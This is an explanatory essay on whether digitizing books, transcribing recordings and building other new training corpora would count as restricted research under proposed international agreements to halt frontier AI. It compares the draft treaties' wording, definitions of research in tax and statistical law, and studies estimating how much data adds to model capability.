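# Does building a new training corpus count as restricted AI research?

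## Why a halt on AI development raises the question of data

A halt agreement is a proposed international agreement to stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can handle many kinds of task. The agreement would work mainly through a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. It would usually restrict some research as well, because better methods can make a model more capable without extra computing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites four proposals to limit frontier AI published between 2023 and 2025. No such agreement is in force.

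Models also need training data, and much of it comes from people who do not work in AI, such as librarians who scan books, archivists who transcribe interviews, and biologists who measure proteins. It is unsettled whether the research restrictions in a halt agreement would apply to them. The answer depends partly on data's contribution to AI progress and partly on what the drafters were trying to stop.

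### Three inputs, one of them easy to count

Accounts of AI progress usually name three inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists them as compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the chips and the operations they perform. Algorithms are the methods that turn those operations into performance, and a model is more efficient if it reaches the same performance with less compute. Data is the information a model trains on, and both its amount and its quality matter. Each year, by the report's figures, the largest models use about five times more training compute, training datasets grow about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold.

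Ben Buchanan named data, algorithms and compute the "AI Triad" in 2020, and as *The LLM Mirage* (2026) recounts, he thought data "overvalued and overhyped" as a strategic choke point. He preferred compute because few places make advanced chips and governments can control their export. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira had earlier favoured data, arguing that feeding more of it to simple algorithms brought more predictable gains than refining the algorithms by hand. *The LLM Mirage* argues that compute-centred policy has lasted because it fits export controls that governments already knew how to enforce. That explanation leaves open how much data matters.

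A compute cap limits one input to AI development but leaves two others, methods and data, free to improve. If better methods and data let a developer reach this year's performance next year with a third of the operations, the best model anyone can lawfully train improves even though the cap has not changed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and they range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that costs 10^24 operations today would cost 10^22 after a little over four years at the threefold rate, or after about thirteen months at the sixtyfold rate. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research as well.

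Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that campaigns for a halt, but others have made similar arguments. Finke, who is at ETH Zürich, assumes an agreement based on a compute limit but says it would not pause AI development, even with the limit set below common practice, because training data quality and algorithms would keep improving. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses an economic model of diminishing returns to scale to argue that restricting total compute may not keep frontier capability scarce, and that regulators might have to look to data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

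*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain in efficiency may result from growing compute, since some innovations help mainly at large scale. If that is right, a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and rates measured during a boom in computing would overstate progress under a halt. Barnett's earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), is somewhat at odds with this, concluding that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic innovation. Both results can be true, because discovering a method may take little compute even where exploiting it takes a lot. Neither paper settles how much data contributes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained and lists data selection among several possible causes, and that kind of accounting can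 reveal little more.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team make these questions concrete in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out a full treaty text with commentary. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that present methods would produce superintelligent systems whose aims nobody could control, and that this would probably lead to human extinction. Even a ten per cent chance of extinction, they argue, would justify a halt lasting perhaps decades. They add that a reader who doubts this argument might still want a halt for other reasons, such as the risk of mass unemployment or the misuse of AI to make weapons.

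The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit first on its Executive Council. A technical body beneath the council would run inspections and keep the rules up to date. The core of the draft is a ladder of thresholds, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that training consists of):

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
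| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, as further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, a hundred times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative figure because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They also allow the technical body to grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

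To enforce its compute limits, the draft would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. That hundredfold gap would keep small unmonitored clusters harmless, but efficiency gains erode this protection.

The draft's second pillar therefore restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It divides this research into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which may not take place. Work on specific applications remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities. Scher and colleagues are uncomfortable with this part of their plan, and write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

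The proposal's case for restricting research is almost entirely about algorithms. It is that AI capability rises through more computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. The concerns are steady yearly gains in efficiency, sudden jumps, and some quite different approach to AI that needs far less hardware. One example of a jump is the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which by one estimate cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The proposal mentions data as a reason why models of a fixed size keep improving, but makes no separate argument about it.

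Scher, one of the four, discusses data at greater length in a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He says that a durable halt would address compute, algorithms and data together, so that advances in one do not undo limits on another. He writes that improvements to training data "might be restricted", though they could be hard to define and classify in an agreement. He deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban, so the paper does not settle which work on data would be restricted.

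None of this is close to becoming law. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. In its *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, MIRI responds that many policies lacked political will until they suddenly gained it. The institute outlines a gradual route: first a joint US–Chinese commitment not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, then shared information about large training runs, then negotiated limits. Readers can examine the draft without sharing MIRI's political hopes.

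### A shelf of books

A county library might hold two hundred parish histories that were printed in small runs decades ago and never scanned. No model would have been trained on them directly, because their text exists only on paper.

A corpus is a body of text, recordings, measurements or worked tasks that someone has assembled for a machine to process. The text files of all two hundred parish histories would be one. Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word book is roughly 120,000 tokens. If the parish histories are that length, the two hundred books total about 24 million tokens.

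Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model picks up general knowledge from a huge mixed corpus, for example by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages and books. Developers then shape the model in post-training, using demonstrations, ratings and graded tasks. For example, a historian might write exemplary answers to questions about land records, and the developer would train the model to answer in the same way. A graded task is a problem with a means of scoring the answers, such as a programming exercise with tests that the finished code must pass. Developers use graded tasks in reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. A set of such tasks, with its software, is called an RL environment.

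A compute cap has little to do with which texts a developer trains on. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, the parameters being the adjustable numbers inside a model. For a model with ten billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP would then cover about 170 billion tokens, or 1.4 million books of the length just given. Under the draft's thresholds, a developer could train a small model from before the agreement on that many books without an inspector's approval. Above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must show the technical body all the training data. But the thresholds themselves are set in operations, and training on two hundred unknown parish histories takes as many operations as training on two hundred copies of an equally long book that every model has already seen, regardless of how much the model learns from each.

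Now follow the shelf through four kinds of work which people tend to lump together as "data".

A volunteer photographs every page, and software turns the images into text. This produces twenty-four million tokens that no developer could have used a month earlier. The process is new corpus creation, which means making material available for training that was not in usable form before.

In curation, an engineer then removes the indexes, the duplicate editions and the pages where the software produced gibberish, and decides how large a share the parish histories should have in a mix with other text. A model may well learn better from the result, but everything in it was already in the files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats collecting and curating data as a single stage of development, which reasonably describes what AI companies do. A treaty needs to separate the two, however,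 because a good filter is a method that its inventor can apply to any text, whereas the scans contain only these books.

Next, someone asks a language model to paraphrase each chapter as a set of questions and answers. The wording is new and the files may be useful, but the facts come from the books and the rest comes from the model. This is called synthetic, or machine-generated, data. Developers use more and more of it in post-training, partly because it saves human labour.

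A rival company can also use the same paraphrase to copy a model. It collects a stronger "teacher" system's answers about the parish histories and trains its own "student" model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already exists, but that it can spread capabilities quickly. Distillation is therefore mainly a proliferation problem for a halt agreement.

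The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because text-recognition software is often itself a trained model that guesses at smudged letters. A workable test is where the information comes from. The scans carry what was on the paper, while a paraphrase adds only what the model supplies. By that test the volunteer's work differs from the other three, and it is also the only one that can go on with no AI developer involved. The volunteer may never have heard of a halt agreement, but once the text is public, any developer can train on it.

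Five practices make new corpora on a scale that might matter: digitizing books, transcribing recordings, licensing closed archives, paying experts to write demonstrations and graded tasks, and building scientific datasets such as protein structures or materials measurements. They have little in common besides their result. Scholars were digitizing books and measuring proteins long before language models existed, while AI companies usually pay experts to write graded tasks because they want a more capable model.

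Judged by its effects, a new corpus works against the halt if it lets developers do more under the same cap, no matter who made it or why. This follows Scher's reasoning about the three inputs. But someone who judges by the activity itself would point out that Scher and colleagues want their restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and that photographing a parish history is not machine-learning research in the ordinary sense. Is making such a corpus capability research, ordinary scholarship, or sometimes one and sometimes the other?

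## What the draft agreements and existing definitions of research say

Whether a ban on AI research would cover a volunteer scanning parish histories for a training corpus depends first on the ban's wording. Three draft treaties treat research differently. Scher and colleagues put their research restrictions in Article VIII of their 2025 draft agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of that agreement's language but has a broader research article. The oldest draft, written by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, has no research article.

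All three are models for future negotiators. According to its annotations, the book version was written with little knowledge of international law, and Scher and colleagues leave many details to unwritten annexes. Differences in wording may therefore be accidental.

### Two versions of Article VIII

| | 2025 agreement | Book version |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | To restrict only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification | To prevent research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or hampers the treaty |
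| First restricted category | Improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" | Improvements to "methods used to create frontier models" |
| Effect required | "Significantly" more capability, or "dramatically" less computing | Any gain in capability, or in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI |
| Remaining categories | Decentralised training; evasion of the compute cap; chip fabrication; chip design | Decentralised training; training on consumer hardware; AI paradigms beyond machine learning; chip fabrication; chip design |
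| Research on specific applications | Permitted and encouraged if it does not advance general capabilities | No exemption |

Data appears in neither list of categories. A new corpus would most plausibly fall under the first category, as an improvement to a method. The 2025 list is open-ended because restricted research "includes" the items on it. *Article VIII* of the book version instead covers research that meets one of its stated conditions.

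The two texts differ sharply in the size of effect they require. Suppose a developer adds the parish histories to its training mix and needs two per cent less computing to reach the same score on a history exam. That is an efficiency gain under the book version, and it would count if a corpus is a method. Nobody would call it dramatic under the 2025 agreement. Scher and colleagues attach no number to "significantly" or "dramatically", but in their commentary they worry about threefold gains every year or a sevenfold jump from one invention. One library's shelf would come nowhere near that, though a programme to scan tens of millions of books might. Article VIII has no rule for adding many small contributions together.

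A team measuring protein structures for a drug-discovery model would fall under the exemption for specific applications, provided that a general-purpose model learned little from the measurements. The exemption fits the library less well, because parish histories serve no particular AI application. The library's better defence is that scanning them is not AI research. Under the book version, the protein team would also have to argue that its work is not AI research, because the exceptions in *Article IV* for medical technology and other safe uses relax the limits on training runs, not on research.

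### Is a corpus a "method"?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a term, in its context and in light of the treaty's purpose. In ordinary English, a method is a way of doing something, and a corpus is the material the method is applied to. This meaning favours the library, but the context is less clear.

In the book version, *Article II* defines "methods used to create frontier models" as the broad set of methods used in AI development. Its examples include model architectures, training algorithms, "data curation" and "data generation". The definition therefore covers selecting and producing data, but it does not mention gathering data from the world by scanning, recording or licensing, although the list is expressly incomplete. In AI work, "data generation" usually means making synthetic data. The phrase could be stretched to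 cover a company that pays historians to write model answers, but it is much harder to argue that a volunteer who photographs a book from the 1920s has generated its text.

Even on a generous reading, the restricted activity is improving a method. Software that reads smudged type better than its predecessors improves a method of obtaining text, while scanning one more book with last year's software only produces more text. On this reading, the book version would restrict the engineer who builds a better scanning system but not the volunteer who uses the old one, even if the volunteer's files do more for the next model. A reader who gives more weight to the treaty's purpose could reply that adding the parish histories to a training mix is itself an improvement in curation. That may be right, but the developer, not the volunteer, decides what goes into the mix.

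Scher and colleagues keep the same definition in their Article II, but their Article VIII refers to methods for *training* general-purpose systems and does not use the defined phrase. They may have wanted a narrower rule that covers only training procedures. It is equally plausible that the definition shows what they count as a method, in which case curation and generation are still covered. Their commentary does not settle the question. They write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train, which sounds broad enough to include building a corpus. But they equate such research with "algorithmic progress", and they bring up data only because people learn from far less of it than models do, which suggests to them that more data-efficient algorithms are waiting to be found. Their worry there is about methods that need less data, not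 about corpora that supply more of it.

Scher's 2026 paper lends some support to the broader reading. Scher, one of the agreement's four drafters, writes that its research restrictions fill the gap left by compute controls, and he includes data as well as algorithms in that gap.

However, Scher's suggestions for coping with the difficulty of defining a data improvement are all use rules, meaning rules that restrict training on data, whoever gathered it. He does not propose a collection rule, which would restrict the gathering itself. An agreement might limit the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may produce it, or the domains that training data covers. Limits on AI-generated data would not affect scanned books, but a limit by domain could. Scher gives an example of a domain limit from another context, in which computer code might make up no more than five per cent of a model's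 training data.

The 2025 agreement contains something close to a use rule. For training runs large enough to need approval, American and Chinese inspectors must both consent in writing, and either side may refuse or require changes. They must check the developer's techniques against an approved list. A corpus is not obviously a technique, but the inspectors can see all the data, and Article IV does not limit their grounds for refusal. Elsewhere in the commentary, Scher and colleagues imagine officials checking training data to make sure nobody is training a model for specifically dangerous tasks, such as automating AI research. The book version also gives officials supervised access to the data, but treats a run as approved if the agency has not responded within thirty days, unless it has asked for more time. Under either text, officials could keep a worrying corpus out of a large training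 run without deciding whether making it was research.

### What paragraph 4 could mean for a supplier

A library that does no restricted research could still supply data to someone who does. Paragraph 4 of the 2025 Article VIII forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research. Its examples are funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. The book version has the same list for what it calls banned research. The list doesn't include supplying data, but it only gives examples, and giving a laboratory the text it needs for a forbidden experiment would be assistance in any normal sense.

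The duty falls on governments. When a project crosses borders, Scher and colleagues want to hold each government involved responsible, for example when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Governments would presumably pass the duty on to companies and individuals through domestic law. A county library is usually a public body, so its acts might count as acts of the state even without such a law.

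If the library knowingly sells the parish histories to a laboratory that is secretly testing a prohibited training method on historical text, paragraph 4 clearly applies. If the library put the scans on its website five years ago and the laboratory downloads them, the library has helped without knowing it. Paragraph 4 does not require knowledge or intent, but national legislators would almost certainly have to add such a requirement, since otherwise any open archive could be liable for what its readers do. If the laboratory is instead using the scans in a lawful training run with approved methods, paragraph 4 does not apply because there is no prohibited research to assist.

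If making the corpus were itself prohibited research, the foundation that pays for the scanners would be funding prohibited research, the university that stores the files would be hosting it, and the archivist who trains the volunteers would be teaching it. How the word "method" is interpreted therefore matters to many more people than those who operate the scanner.

Classifying the work as controlled research would have milder consequences. Paragraph 4 covers only prohibited research, so it would not apply to funders and hosts, but the government would have to monitor the project and open it to international review. Article IX makes this slightly less clear in both texts, because it calls for penalties against all restricted research, including controlled research. The drafters probably meant the penalties for prohibited research and for controlled research that escapes monitoring.

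### Who can change the categories

These readings could change. Each party to the 2025 agreement would send a representative to a Research Controls division inside the technical body. The division would decide which restricted research is controlled and which is prohibited, and it would answer questions about the boundaries, so a library in doubt could ask. Article VIII also lets the division change the definition of restricted research "in response to changing conditions". If new corpora were found to be driving progress under the compute cap, the division could try to add them.

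It is unclear how a new category of restricted research would be added. Article VIII refers to the procedure in Article III, under which the technical body proposes changes to technical definitions. But Article III lists only Articles IV to VII, IX and X, and omits Article VIII. The clause on revising the agreement also omits it. This looks like a mistake, since the corresponding list in the book version includes Article VIII. Still, under the 2025 text, a government that objected to a new category could argue that the ordinary procedure does not cover research.

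Under an emergency procedure, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, may change the boundaries of restricted research at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto approval. Large-scale digitization could therefore, in principle, become restricted overnight, but either country could make the restriction lapse after thirty days. In the book version, a fifteen-member council tries for consensus and, after 24 hours, decides by a majority of those voting, so several governments with large digitization programmes could be outvoted.

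A library might still object that the division can redefine restricted *research* but cannot classify something as research when it isn't. Scher and colleagues would require an amendment for any fundamental revision of an article's purpose. This would protect the library less than it seems to, because an amendment needs only the consensus of the same Executive Council. Under the 2025 agreement, the same two governments would ultimately decide both redefinitions and amendments.

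### The 2023 draft and the falling cap

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that raises AI capabilities or reduces the computing, data, time or cost needed to build advanced systems. A newly scanned library doesn't reduce the amount of data developers need. It could qualify only as a technique that raises capabilities, which again raises the question of whether a corpus is a method.

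The problem has no legal consequence in this treaty because none of the operative articles uses the defined term. The parties would ban AI systems above a compute cap and meet at least once a year to review the cap, recognising that algorithmic progress and other improvements will reduce the computing that dangerous systems require. If new data made models more capable, the parties could lower the cap without needing to know which library or laboratory had caused the improvement. The volunteer could continue scanning under this treaty.

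Scher and colleagues would not rely on a falling cap alone. They argue that if efficiency keeps improving at its past rate, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and that governments may be unable to monitor those computers and should not want to. A falling cap therefore works best when efficiency improves slowly. Whether it could offset the gains from new corpora depends on how large those gains are.

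### How other systems define research

Both versions of Article II define chips, training runs and clusters in detail, but neither defines "research". Statisticians and tax authorities have had to define it for decades because money depends on the definition, and some of their rules deal directly with data collection. None of these rules was written for a halt on AI. The county library's two hundred parish histories are a convenient case for testing them.

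The OECD's *Frascati Manual*, the international guide to measuring research and development, describes R&D as creative and systematic work that increases the stock of knowledge or devises new applications of it. The current edition requires the work to be novel and uncertain in outcome, among other criteria. The manual counts data collection as R&D when it is done solely or primarily for a research project, but excludes general-purpose collection such as routine mapping or weather observation. If the library scans the histories for its readers, it is not doing R&D, even if a linguist later finds the scans useful. The same scanning would be part of an R&D project if the linguist commissioned it for a study of dialect, or if an AI developer commissioned it for an experiment.

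This distinction would protect most ordinary scholarship under a halt agreement, but it depends on the collector's reasons rather than on how the corpus affects a model. A developer could also wait for someone else to digitize the books for general purposes.

Section 41 of the US Internal Revenue Code gives companies a tax credit for research that seeks technological information through a process of experimentation. It excludes "routine data collection", market research, ordinary quality-control testing, and research in the social sciences, arts and humanities. Photographing the parish histories with standard equipment would be routine whoever paid for it. Developing software to read type that no existing program can read might well involve experimentation, and a company could have a claim for that part of the job. Scanning ten million books by an established process is as routine as scanning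 two hundred, although the larger project is the one that might concern inspectors enforcing a halt. A ban that borrowed this exclusion would therefore miss industrial-scale scanning, even though it would cover small projects that required experimentation.

Since April 2023, companies in the United Kingdom have been able to claim R&D tax relief on the cost of data licences if they use the data in qualifying research. Such research must seek an advance in science or technology by resolving a scientific or technological uncertainty. The library's scanning would not meet that standard, but a software company that licensed the finished scans for a qualifying project could claim the fee as a research cost. The library would have supplied an input to research without doing any research itself, which is roughly the supplier's position under paragraph 4.

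The 2025 *System of National Accounts*, the international standard behind figures such as GDP, treats data as a produced asset, separate from research and development, if an organisation uses it in production for more than a year. The 2008 standard counted databases but generally left out the value of the information in them. Because the 2025 test depends on production and lasting use, the scans could count as a data asset whether the library made them for genealogists or for an AI company, and whether it used old equipment or new. A treaty that borrowed this category could name data directly instead of stretching the word "method" to include it. But the category would also cover customer records, weather archives and much other data with no bearing on superintelligence.

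A ban would also reverse companies' incentives. A company claiming a tax credit wants its work to look like research, and tax inspectors challenge that claim. Under a ban, the same company would want its work to look like routine data collection for general purposes, and inspectors would have to show that it was research.

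## How much new data adds to capability

The draft agreements' treatment of a corpus would depend partly on how much it improves a model. Researchers usually express such an improvement as a compute efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

Suppose a developer needs 8 × 10^21 FLOP to train a model that scores 60 per cent on a history exam. With a better corpus, a model reaches the same score after 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fourfold gain. Anson Ho, who studies AI progress at the research institute Epoch AI, explains that such a gain works like a larger computing budget. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could now train a model as good as one that previously needed 4 × 10^24.

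That last step assumes the gain stays the same as training runs grow, but it often changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) therefore defines the gain as a function of the compute used. The gain also depends on the test, since a corpus that helps with a history exam may do nothing for programming.

### Seven years of recipes and corpora

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that directly compares data and methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public corpus and one published recipe for building and training a model. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve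 a model.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these recipes and corpora from scratch at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied model size to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not use loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, because it depends on the text being predicted, and they were changing the text.

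At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a compute efficiency gain of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7. Patel and Han also scored all 49 pairings of recipe and corpus at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. An additive model with one term for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores, so a better corpus helped by roughly the same number of points whichever recipe they used. They trained each pairing only once, so they can't separate real interactions between recipe and corpus from noise in the remaining 12 per cent.

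However, the combined efficiency gain is smaller than the product of the two separate gains. Twelve times 3.7 is about 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. Similarly, when Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements in model design, they got a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. Data's share of progress therefore depends on whether one counts the better corpus before or after the better recipe.

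The 12-fold gain comes mainly from curation, which is the larger difficulty for a halt agreement. Patel and Han note that most of their corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The amount of text can't explain the result. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that. The newer corpora did better largely because their makers extracted and chose the text more carefully. Gathering still played some part, because a bigger crawl gives a filter more to choose from, but nobody in this experiment scanned a book or recorded an interview. Patel and Han say that they did not investigate new sources, data written by experts, or synthetic data.

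Patel and Han came closest to testing new sources with the Pile, a corpus that combines 22 sources, including medical and scientific papers, computer code, patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings. It did worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think the questions in OLMES resemble ordinary English web prose, so training on patents does little to improve a model's score. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it holds far more text. They also had to extrapolate to estimate the Pile's gain. For these reasons, and because a test of legal reasoning might have reversed the ranking, the Pile's poor result is weak evidence against new sources.

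The experiment was also very small. Its largest runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the 2025 agreement would allow, and sixteen H100 chips could finish one in about ten minutes. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from careful data selection, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* reports that minor changes to a small run's settings can flip its conclusions about data quality. Patel and Han tuned the learning rate, which they considered the most important setting, but could not tune everything. They add that better model designs mattered mostly by making very large runs possible, a benefit that no small experiment can detect.

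### Better data without new data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had earlier suggested an experiment much like this one and bet that the datasets would matter most. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning any progress that compute does not explain. Millidge argues that much of this remainder is progress in data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He credits the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and much closer to the tasks developers measure. He also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, each with revenue of around $1 billion, most of which he believes comes from AI laboratories.

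Millidge says he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed evidence. His "better data" includes filtered web pages, which are curation, and machine-written maths problems, which are synthetic data. It also includes the questions, worked answers and practice environments that companies pay people to make, and only these are new corpora. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), he describes training as compressing the distribution of the data into the model, which explains why he expects the choice of data to matter so much. But a developer can change that distribution by reweighting old text as well as by finding new text.

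He reasons that if laboratories must pay experts to cover one skill after another, their models still lack the general ability to learn that human-level AI would need. He thinks such work would be slow and expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. If he is right, the steady accumulation of expert-made data is less of a threat to a halt agreement than its contribution to benchmark scores suggests. But his argument would be much weaker if training on many separate skills eventually taught models to learn new ones by themselves.

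Ho, at Epoch AI, largely accepts Millidge's argument. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold, and that most of this comes from better data. He thinks the best evidence is synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the compute, though this excludes the compute used to train the teacher. More importantly, a ban on new corpora would not restrict distillation.

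Ho is still not convinced that better data is enough to explain the measured progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also find very fast progress. But he notes that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need larger training runs.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, offers a rough check. It compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent program that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving breaks down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from technical optimisation and 8× from better data. Its author chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600. The 8× for data is close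 to Patel and Han's 12×, but it is a guess, and like their figure it describes a move from Reddit links to carefully selected educational web pages.

Gundlach and colleagues give data a much smaller role. In their revised figures, they account for a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Two changes make up 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text. They cite an estimate that data contributed at most a threefold gain, but consider it too uncertain to include in the total. In their own experiments, they trained every model on the same web corpus and compared the models by loss, so their method could not have revealed a benefit from better text. Much of the apparent conflict with Patel and Han comes from this difference in measurement.

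Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, made a similar point when readers tried to infer data's share from the improvement the paper left unexplained. He replied that the paper does not attribute that gap to data, that it measures loss rather than performance on tasks, and that its results do not show that "better data has made all the difference". The revised paper cites Patel and Han and acknowledges that newer datasets might have a larger effect.

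These findings bear on how fast AI would progress under a cap on training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach's figures to estimate that algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, instead of every 7 with growing compute. Forethought infers that the case for banning research is weaker than Scher and colleagues supposed. But if gains from data do not depend on larger runs, they would make up a larger share of the progress that still occurred under a cap. Ho also raises this possibility, suggesting that better practice environments might get around a shortage of compute.

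Gains from curation, by contrast, may shrink with scale. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows that the best selection of data changes with the compute budget, because a strict filter leaves little text, which a long run must then repeat. Forethought describes a later paper that claims filtering stops helping once compute is large enough. If so, a cap would keep developers at sizes where careful selection is more useful than in an unlimited run. Selection still seems to help at around eight billion parameters. A model trained on the curated corpus in *DataComp-LM* performs similarly to Llama 3 8B across 53 language tasks and took 6.6 times less compute to train. An agreement that restricted new corpora but not filtering would not limit this kind of progress.

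### Old algorithms and young datasets

Wissner-Gross's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an older piece in Edge, deals more directly with new corpora. It compares the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each of six well-known breakthroughs.

| Breakthrough | Age of the algorithm | Dataset | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 years |
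| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Web and news pages | Under a year |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 8.6 million documents, including Wikipedia | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 years | 1.5 million labelled images | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | More than fifty games | 2 years |

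On average, the breakthroughs came about 18 years after the algorithm and under three years after the dataset. Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets may have been the limiting factor, and that better ones might bring breakthroughs much sooner. Several of these datasets were new corpora that people had to create by reading newspaper articles aloud or labeling images.

The comparison suggests a cause but cannot establish one. Wissner-Gross started from successes, so the list leaves out datasets that led nowhere. He dated each algorithm from its first publication, although the winning systems generally used later variants. Researchers may also have built the datasets only once they had chips fast enough to use them, in which case hardware was the limiting factor. Each system also did only one kind of task. The labelled images made a better image classifier, which under the 2025 agreement would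 probably count as permitted work on a specific application. A general-purpose model trained on trillions of tokens already has much more data, so adding one dataset may change it less.

### A training run at the cap

Even if data can matter this much, the arithmetic of the 10^24 cap suggests that a halt would not need to control the total supply of text. Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, for N parameters and D tokens. A common recommendation for getting the most from a given amount of compute is 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives 10^24 = 120N², so the largest lawful run would train a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens.

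Developers often train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes 10^24 = 1,200N², which gives about 29 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and for repeated use of the same text. The run with 20 tokens per parameter would use 0.6 per cent of that, and the run with 200 would use 1.9 per cent. Epoch AI gives the estimate a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Even at the lower figure, the run with 200 tokens per parameter would need less than 6 per cent of the stock.

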